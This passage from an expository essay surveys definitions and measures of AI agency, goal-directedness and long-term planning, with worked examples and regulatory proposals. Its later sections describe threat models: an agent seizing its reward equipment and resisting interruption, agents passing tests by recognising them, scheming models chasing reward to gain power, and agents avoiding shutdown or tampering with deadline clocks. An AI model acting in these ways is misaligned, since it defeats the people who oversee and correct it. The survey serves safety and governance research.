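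Turner also changed position on whether optimal policies are the right thing to study. In an online exchange, another researcher objected that an optimal policy for any realistic environment would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation, so we could learn little from it about real agents. Turner first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later called this a serious mistake. Turner's revised view is that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in planning, but not about the reward function used to train it. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), Turner still worries about people instructing AI agents to complete large projects, but finds no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity's existence without such instructions.

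*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals, and the second is that many agents will pursue them. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument that AI will disempower humanity requires an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power however much it harms others. Thorstad concludes that neither the theorem nor the usual informal arguments establish this claim.

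The theorem's treatment of goals supports this conclusion. A reward function includes everything an agent cares about, so one that heavily penalised robbery would make robbery suboptimal. The theorem implies that such reward functions may be a minority of the possible rearrangements, but it can't show whether training will produce one of them.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research, which shows that it can recognise a bad interpretation of an instruction. This is weaker evidence about how a model would act during a long task, because describing the right choice is easier than making it under pressure to succeed.

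### Intelligence as success at instrumental goals

In *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* (2025), Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests defining an agent's intelligence as the extent to which it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, since an agent with a good strategy may still fail.

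Unlike universal intelligence, the proposal does not penalise agents for having unusual goals. A machine that makes paperclips should not be rated less intelligent for making few staples. Both paperclip machines and staple machines need energy, so we can compare how well they obtain it without knowing each machine's goal.

Taylor then suggests that we could first measure intelligence and then look for differences between equally intelligent agents, rather than starting with an agent's goal and measuring how well the agent pursues it. The paperclip and staple machines might behave alike for a long time and differ only in what they eventually produce, and we could call that a difference in goals. Other changes would also affect intelligence. An agent altered so that it sometimes dug a ditch and filled it in again would waste effort it could have used to acquire energy.

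Under this definition, patience is usually part of intelligence. An agent that wants results immediately has little reason to build a power station first, so it will score poorly even if it is excellent at getting what it wants today. This puts Taylor closer to Levin, who ranks agents partly by how far ahead their concerns extend, than to Bostrom, who treats intelligence and goals as almost independent. Taylor adds that extreme patience can be unintelligent, for example if an agent devotes too many resources to unlikely schemes to prevent the heat death of the universe.

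The definition doesn't entirely remove the effect of goals. An agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would score very low, however efficiently it did so. Other goals might raise an agent's score by accident. Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics, some of which want to arrange matter in patterns that happen to be working quantum computers. The agents with that goal would gain computing power that the others never thought to look for.

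In the four-outcome world, an agent that wants A and goes straight there has done as well as it could. But it has given up more options than an agent that goes to the hub, so on that evidence alone it would seem less intelligent. Testing agents in many environments would reduce this problem, but not for an agent whose goals rarely require preparation.

Taylor doesn't give a formula. POWER could supply one, but someone would have to decide whose discount factor, γ, to use. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 moves from start to hub. Its POWER rises from 0.68 to 0.75 when calculated with its own γ, but falls from 0.78 to 0.75 when calculated with γ = 0.9. Using each agent's own γ would remove the penalty for impatience, while using one γ for everyone would bring back the arbitrary number that Legg and Hutter tried to avoid.

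One reader of Taylor's post objected that the link between intelligence and instrumental goals should be a theorem, not a definition. The reader saw intelligence as the ability to do well in any game, including one that ends after a single move, and argued that instrumental goals matter only in games with several moves, where an agent can gain something now and use it later. Taylor replied that games with several moves matter more in practice, since inventing a technology takes many steps. Taylor added that scoring accuracy has the original problem even for a single question, because a system that deliberately gave wrong answers would seem unintelligent.

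Taylor's reply explains why a measure based on instrumental goals would be useful, but the objection to using it as a definition still seems right. Whether intelligent agents tend to seek power is a question about the world if we define intelligence as skill at achieving any goal, and Turner's theorems and Thorstad's criticisms both bear on it. If we instead define intelligence as success at acquiring power and resources, the tendency becomes true by definition, and a person who could rob a bank but chooses not to counts as slightly less intelligent for refusing.

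## When does a system count as an agent and not merely a mechanism?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the influential proposal that a system counts as an agent if we can predict its behaviour better by supposing that it has goals and beliefs than by working out its mechanics. Universal intelligence, optimisation power, empowerment and POWER don't settle whether a system is an agent, because we have to identify an agent before we can apply any of them.

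Any behaviour fits some goal, so a useful test for agency has to exclude trivial goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which we could describe as wanting the room at 20°. We could also describe a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any system, since every action is then equally good.

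### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, we rely on what we know about its design and purpose. From the intentional stance, we predict its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" that acts on beliefs and desires.

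*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so physics predicts its path better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating below the set temperature" and "it tries to keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. The last example is a game-playing computer, such as the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

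The intentional stance is also useful for current AI systems. Levine accepts that a calculator has no goals of its own, but points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the person operating it asks what it was trying to do.

The intentional stance helps some predictors more than others. Someone who could quickly follow every calculation in AlphaGo's network would gain less from assuming it wants to win.

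### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They start by giving the two hypotheses equal probability, and then update with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + R)

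G is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals an agent might have, and R is the same average over all the rules a device might follow.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent in the four-outcome world is equally likely to want A, B, C or D, and always gets what it wants. A device has one fixed move at the start and another at the hub, which allows six possible rules, all equally likely. Suppose also that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device before we observe it. An agent goes to B with probability 1/4 (G) and a device does so with probability 1/6 (R), so a system that goes to B has a 60% chance of being an agent. If the system goes to A, G is still 1/4 but R is 1/2, because three of the six rules begin by going left, and the chance that it is an agent is 33%. Seeing the same behaviour again would not change these figures, because every goal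 or rule that fits the first run also predicts the second.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each move by a device depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and took the shortest path to it, apart from occasional mistakes.

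| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | Agent | Over 600 trillion to 1 |
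| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

An agent can therefore be inefficient and still be recognisable as one. The balloon in the fourth row was hard to reach, so getting there at all was good evidence of a goal. The system in the fifth row counted as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally. Its path was a very poor route to any single balloon, so without that allowance a device explained it better.

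These results also depend on which goals and rules the observer considers. The only goals in the calculation were the four balloons, so it did not test the possible explanation that the system in the second row wants to avoid walls.

Considering every possible rule creates a different problem, because a program that works out how to achieve a goal and then does it is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. If we weight rules only by their simplicity, describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program to the description, and the distinction between agents and devices becomes weak. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. They notice that almost everything might then look like an agent, because descriptions of something as an agent aren't penalised for planning time. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated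 goals, but someone has to set the balance between the two penalties.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method could mistake it for an agent that wants to stop the water. The paper adds that if a system has very few possible behaviours, a rule is already so short that a goal can't describe the system more briefly.

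"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

In one example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually moves the wrong way, these figures reverse. A mouse that wants cheese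 and has learned about the change will start going left.

Further experiments can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system under several assumptions, mainly that agents always choose the best policy available and that they learn about each change the experimenters make.

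The heating thermostat from the first section, rewired to an air conditioner, fails this test. To hold the room at its target temperature, it would have to reverse its policy and send its signal only when the room was too warm, and it can't do this.

A thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control an air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone is not. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy is fixed. On this account, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

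In the four-outcome world, the adaptation test distinguishes two systems that otherwise look identical. One follows the fixed rule "from start go right, from hub go to B", and the other plans a route to B. If we swap the effects of left and right at start, the fixed rule leads to A, while a planner that has information about the swap goes left and still reaches B.

In practice, it is hard to give the system a fair chance to learn about the change. We can tell a person, but a mouse may need many trials. A system might have a goal and still fail the test because it has no way to discover that its actions now have different effects.

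### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) return to Dennett's idea of prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, but treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They call a system goal-directed to the extent that a utility function helps us predict its decisions better than uniform chance.

A goal doesn't determine behaviour by itself, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches this level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

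e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where β represents how consistently the agent pursues the goal. If β is 0, it acts at random. As β increases, it becomes more and more likely to choose the best action.

They then find the value of β that best predicts the system's actual policy, π, and compare this prediction with chance. The result is the maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [log₂ p(action) − log₂(1/n)]

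Here p(action) is the probability the model assigns to the action the system takes, and n is the number of actions available. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and the average covers everything that might happen under π. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this choice a probability of 80%, which makes the mouse's goal-directedness 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit.

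In the four-outcome world, an agent that always reaches B makes one choice between two actions and another among three. If we assume that it wants B and let β become very large, we can predict both choices with certainty. The score is therefore log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. An agent that always reaches A makes only one choice that matters, so it scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

| What the system does | Assumed utility function | MEG in bits |
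|---|---|---|
| Always reaches B | B is best | 2.58 |
| Always reaches A | A is best | 1 |
| Always reaches A | 1 for B, 0.3 for A, 0 for C and D | Almost 0 |
| Chooses at random | Any | 0 |
| Always reaches D | D is worst, the others are equal | 2.58 |

The third row is low because an agent that always goes to A earns 0.3, while one that acts at random earns about 0.32 on average. The rewards are therefore almost no help in explaining why it goes left.

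The figures for reaching B and A equal the optimisation power of those outcomes when random actions are the default. But optimisation power also gives 2.58 bits to an agent that reaches B by luck, whereas MEG measures a whole policy and gives 0 to one that chooses at random. MEG also doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, because if we multiply every utility by 100, a β 100 times smaller makes exactly the same predictions.

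The last row has a high score because β can be negative, and an agent that reliably gets the worst outcome is as predictable as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The rewired thermostat shows why this might matter. In a simple model where it either switches its signal on or leaves it off, it chooses the best action for its target when it controls a heater and the worst when it controls an air conditioner. Without the negative sign, it scores 1 bit per decision in both cases.

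If we don't know a system's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that gives the highest score. This brings back the problem of trivial goals, because a function that rewarded the system's own actions would give any fixed policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the utility function depend only on chosen variables, such as the states the system reaches. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. The restriction makes no difference in the four-outcome world, because each path leads to a different final state, so every fixed rule still looks fully directed at the state it reaches.

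They tested both versions of the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. Both scores fell towards 0 as they made the agent's actions more random. They then kept its policy optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to four. With the true rewards as the utility function, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural units, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. When they searched for the best utility function instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want those in particular.

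The search can miss the best utility function, so its results are only lower bounds. For the one-square goal, it found a score of 34.3, although the true rewards had already given 37.8. The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

### How fully do language models use their abilities?

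A system can score poorly on MEG because it lacks ability, even if it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two, so they compared each model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm in height, and a model can judge heights well enough to average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it has gained 1.5 cm over chance out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the model used its relevant abilities fully, even if it did not do the task perfectly. In the four-outcome world, an agent that can plan a route to B but settles for A scores −0.02.

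Everitt and colleagues gave language models four tasks with simulated blocks, all described in text:

- In the information-gathering task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%.
- In the cognitive-effort task, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
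- In the plan-and-execute task, it also had to build these towers. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work.
- The combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

To find out what was attainable, they tested each ability separately. For example, they asked a model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest.

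The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the information-gathering or combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with results near enough to 1 (fully goal-directed) that the difference might have been due to chance.

The models often took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring.

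Goal-directedness differed from performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well there as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models on the full task, so its goal-directedness was lower.

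The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about them. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered its performance.

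To test whether long conversations had confused the models, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

A low score might still reflect a different goal. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. All the tasks also involved blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The results therefore don't show how fully current models use their abilities.

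### Does agency depend on the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model someone used to describe it.

MacDermott and colleagues give some examples of agents that can't affect whether they reach their goal. A mouse searching for cheese where there is none looks the same as a mouse wandering about. A mouse near a black hole ends up inside it whichever way it goes, whether or not it wants to. Their goal-directedness score, MEG, is 0 in both cases. They can accept this because they treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove that a goal is absent.

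Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. We could test this by changing the cheese, but each result would still fit more than one goal. Similarly, an agent that always goes to B might want to be in B, or might just want to avoid A, C and D.

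Beliefs add to the uncertainty. Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a world model. An agent that goes left to A might want A, or it might want B and believe that B is on the left.

Other agents complicate the measurement further. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the best move for each depends on how the other reasons. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable in larger ones.

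Looking inside a system may not settle whether it is an agent. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many different ways for the goal to leave a recognisable trace. This is weak evidence about larger systems because, as they acknowledge, a better program might have found a pattern.

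Abel and colleagues start their more general argument from a standard account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that we have to make a choice of our own before we can decide whether a system meets each condition, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that when a person feels their way with a stick, we can treat the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, to decide whether a system is the source of its actions, we have to choose which causes to include in our description. Kenton and colleagues agree that their own test depends on this choice. Whether a system adapts also depends on what we mean by adapting. A fixed policy adapts if that means responding differently to different inputs, but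 not if it means changing its response to a given input.

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The thermostat adapts to the temperature but not to a change in its wiring, and it passes only if the boundary includes its designers.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't show that all frames are equally good. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and we can still measure it once we specify the frame. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain a system. By that standard, "it wants to convince us that it is a rock" is a poor description, because it predicts nothing we didn't already expect. The comparison with speed is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting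 a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically.

Even Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. For example, the scores in Everitt and colleagues' study show that GPT-4o used less of its ability on a long task than on a short one, though they don't establish whether it really has goals.

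### Agents that don't look far ahead

None of these tests requires a long horizon. The mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the highest possible MEG for its situation with a single decision. We naturally take the intentional stance towards AlphaGo's network, although it can play well without searching through future moves. An agent that looks only one step ahead can pass the adaptation test in the four-outcome world. If we swap the effects of left and right and the agent learns about the swap, it goes right to collect the 0.3 at A.

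MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through some earlier state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the later outcome. In their example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This makes distant goals easier to detect, because evidence of them appears early, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent cares about next week. An agent that wants to be in C at step 100 behaves the same as one that wants to be there at step 2, and both score 2.58 bits.

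A system can raise its score by making more decisions, without any more foresight. A thermostat that correctly switches a heater on or off a thousand times scores 1,000 bits in the simple model above, far more than an agent that plans a route to B. Anyone who thinks a thermostat is too simple to be an agent needs a further condition, such as long-term planning.

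## When is long-term planning made the mark of agency?

Researchers make long-term planning an explicit condition of agency mainly when they write about AI safety and regulation, because they want to single out systems that people might be unable to control. There is no reason to regulate a thermostat, even one that makes a thousand correct decisions, but a system that pursues a goal for months has time to acquire resources and get around the people who might stop it.

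### Four features of agentic systems

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They want to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they list four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
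- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long period.

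Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. They call many factory robots autonomous because the robots work for long periods without an operator, but don't call them agents because they affect only the product they are making.

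The definition of long-term planning is broader than its name suggests. A climate model that predicts temperatures for 2100 meets the part about predictions, although it makes no choices. An agent that goes from start to hub to B in the four-outcome world makes only two decisions, but that is enough to meet the part about dependent decisions. Neither would score highly on all four features. However, the list of features doesn't weight them, so it can't be used to rank a system that plans far ahead under close supervision against one that acts directly on short plans.

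### A category for regulators

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell defined a category of agent solely by planning. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects that plan to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Their main recommendation, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, is that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

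Cohen explained the reasoning in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. The main example of a long-term planning agent is a reinforcement learning system that maximises reward over a long period. The system receives its reward through physical equipment, and a capable enough agent would consider whether it could get more reward by taking control of that equipment. If it succeeded, it could set its reward to the maximum. It would then have a reason to prevent anyone from interrupting it, and since the chance of interruption never falls to zero, it would always have some further threat to remove.

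Cohen accepts that a system can meet the definition without being dangerous. Some long-term planning agents could be "not only benign but magnificent", but nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control and would choose not to. Testing is also unreliable, because a realistic test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, and a simulated test works only until an agent recognises it and behaves well to pass. Even after years of successful tests on weaker agents, we would know little about how the first agent able to recognise the test would behave.

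The proposed ban would apply only above some level of capability, so regulators would need a proxy for it. Cohen suggests listing the dangerous capabilities that would let an agent escape, and estimating the resources and kind of training needed to produce them. One crude measure is the number of calculations used in training. Cohen thought the safe limit might be 10 to the power of "20 something" or perhaps "30 something", a range that covers a factor of billions. Neither proxy measures how far ahead a system plans. Regulators would use the definition to identify the kind of system and the proxies to decide which systems of that kind to prohibit.

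*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a guide for developers written by researchers, cites the proposed ban as a warning to take seriously. It warns that long-term planning agents could develop incentives to deceive people and undermine human control. It advises developers to be very cautious but doesn't adopt the ban.

### Profiles instead of a threshold

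*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters, so a minor effect on the physical world can count the same as a larger effect that depends on people carrying out the agent's suggestions. Goal complexity depends on how many subgoals the agent must identify, order and balance, and generality is the range of tasks it can do.

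They rated four systems, all of which are now several years old or have newer versions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Planning length has only a small role in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of agency. They suggest it as one proxy for goal complexity, measured by comparing an AI's tasks with the work people need to do to complete them. But a system that plans further ahead can score lower on goal complexity. AlphaGo searches many moves ahead and scores 2, because all its moves serve the single goal of winning. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 3 because it can respond sensibly to many complicated requests, although it can't reason through the harder ones step by step.

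Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards institute NIST as sorting systems by their overall level of risk. They propose adding agentic profiles to this approach. An agent's autonomy would then determine how closely people monitor it, and its efficacy would determine what safety measures it needs. A profile can change even if the underlying model doesn't. For example, giving a language model access to a web browser raises its efficacy.

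### Definitions that leave planning length out

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also write for regulators, but they propose measuring agency by three dimensions instead of planning length: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (how well it keeps pursuing a goal after a setback). They want to measure agency separately from intelligence, and they object that tests of whether an AI can complete long tasks mix the two. They propose to estimate each dimension from the model's internal activity and adjust it with a "slider", though they haven't yet tested this.

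*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) requires that an agent persist over time, decide when to act, pursue goals and operate in an environment that nobody has fully specified in advance. Recent agents differ from older software because they work out a new course of action after receiving a goal. A program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state may run for years, but it only applies corrections that a developer chose beforehand.

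An agent can carry out a long task without having decided to start it. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) describes most current systems as still reactive because they can carry out many steps but start only when a request, schedule or event activates them. For Ferreira, greater agency lies in judging whether to act at all, and when it would be better to ask, wait or do nothing.

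Suppose a company tells a coding agent to fix a bug in a program. The agent spends several hours finding the cause, editing the code and running tests, and then releases the new version without asking anyone.

| Definition | Classification of the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Strongly agentic. It chooses its own method, acts directly, aims to pass the tests, and makes later edits that depend on earlier ones. |
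| Cohen and co-authors | A long-term planning agent only if its developers designed it to choose plans by their long-run results, and if several hours counts as long. |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Probably close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, at 3, 3, 4 and 3. |
| Boddy and Joseph | High in independent operation, and high in goal persistence if it tries another repair when one fails. One task can't show its preference rigidity. |
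| Foster | An agent, if it keeps its state over time and decides for itself when to act. |
| Ferreira | A delegated agent, because it acts for a developer, and mostly reactive. |

If the company required a programmer to approve the release, the agent would have less direct impact and less autonomy, but it would plan just as far ahead. A regulator can therefore learn little from the length of the agent's plans about how much harm it could do without anyone noticing.

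### Planning far ahead and caring about the far future

Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), says that a system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. The definition deliberately doesn't require the objectives to be long-term. AlphaGo meets it, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet it either, unless it chose that text to advance some objective of its own.

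Carlsmith thinks long-term objectives matter for a different reason. They give a system more time to gain and use power, and they can make a temporary sacrifice worthwhile, such as behaving well until people trust it. Suppose two systems each run a factory and plan 180 days ahead. One has to produce as much as possible before a deadline in 180 days, and the other has no deadline. Each day, either system can give up one unit of output to install equipment that adds 0.01 units to its output on every later day.

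On the first day, both systems plan 180 days ahead and make the same choice. The system with the deadline gains from installing equipment only while more than 100 days remain, so it stops after about 80 days. The system without a deadline always plans another 180 days ahead. Each installation uses 1 unit and returns 1.8 units within that period, so this system never stops installing equipment.

A system with a fixed deadline loses nothing by shutting down once the deadline has passed, whereas one that always looks six months ahead always has future output to protect, and so a reason to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith similarly expects agents with short-term objectives to be more willing to give up power when they have finished with it. But a deadline offers limited protection, because a very capable system could do great harm in less than six months and might be able to gain time by interfering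 with the clock that measures the deadline.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes shorter-term from longer-term goals by how a model is trained. An episode is roughly the period beyond which a model can ignore whatever happens without being penalised in training. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that period. A single game of chess may or may not be an episode, because training might also reward a move's effects on later games.

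Beyond-episode goals need not concern the distant future. If episodes last an hour, a goal for tomorrow lies beyond the episode, and if they last a year, the factory's deadline falls within one. These goals matter to Carlsmith because a model that has one may seek high reward during training as a way to gain power later. One employee might want good performance reviews for their own sake, while another wants them to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. Both try to impress the reviewer, so their behaviour at work might not reveal their different motives.

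Carlsmith warns against assuming that a model trained to get reward will want reward over all time. Training directly favours reward only within the episode. A model might acquire a longer-term goal anyway, but the claim that it would needs further argument.

### An agent with a short horizon and no end

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead. At each step, the agent uses what it has learned to build a model of the world that ends after N steps. It finds the best policy for that modeled world, takes the action the policy recommends, then repeats the process from its new state. The planning is deliberately inaccurate, because the real world continues after step N.

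Holtman lists three benefits of this limit for safety:

- The agent never starts a plan that requires an investment now and pays off only after more than N steps, so people can predict its behaviour more easily.
- Mistakes in its reward function about events in the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
- In a conflict, people could exploit its inability to look further ahead.

The limit rules out any single investment that takes more than N steps to produce a net gain, but not a long series of investments that each do so in time. With N set at 90 days, the factory system would never install equipment, because each installation would use 1 unit and return only 0.9. With N set at 180 days, it would install equipment every day. After ten years it would have added 36.5 units to its daily output without ever planning more than 180 days ahead. An agent could accumulate money or influence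 in the same way. The limit also doesn't prevent harmful actions that benefit the agent within N steps, and Holtman uses separate safeguards, including an emergency stop button and an automatic stop after a fixed running time.

Cohen's design, Boxed Myopic AI, limits the agent's objective instead. A reinforcement learning agent talks to a person inside a sealed room and maximizes only its reward for the current episode. The episode ends when the person presses a button to open the door, before any information leaves the room, so nothing that happens afterward can affect the reward. The agent might be able to predict how its advice would change the world, but it would have no incentive to influence those changes. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

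Short horizons also make agents less useful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses systems that maximise only the reward at the current step. The user must then work out which early actions lead to later success and reward each one, which leaves the agent less room to find a solution the user hadn't thought of. The user is also responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences. Carlsmith expects strong demand for agents without this restriction, because people want to automate work with long-term aims, such as running companies and managing scientific experiments.

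### Problems with using the criterion

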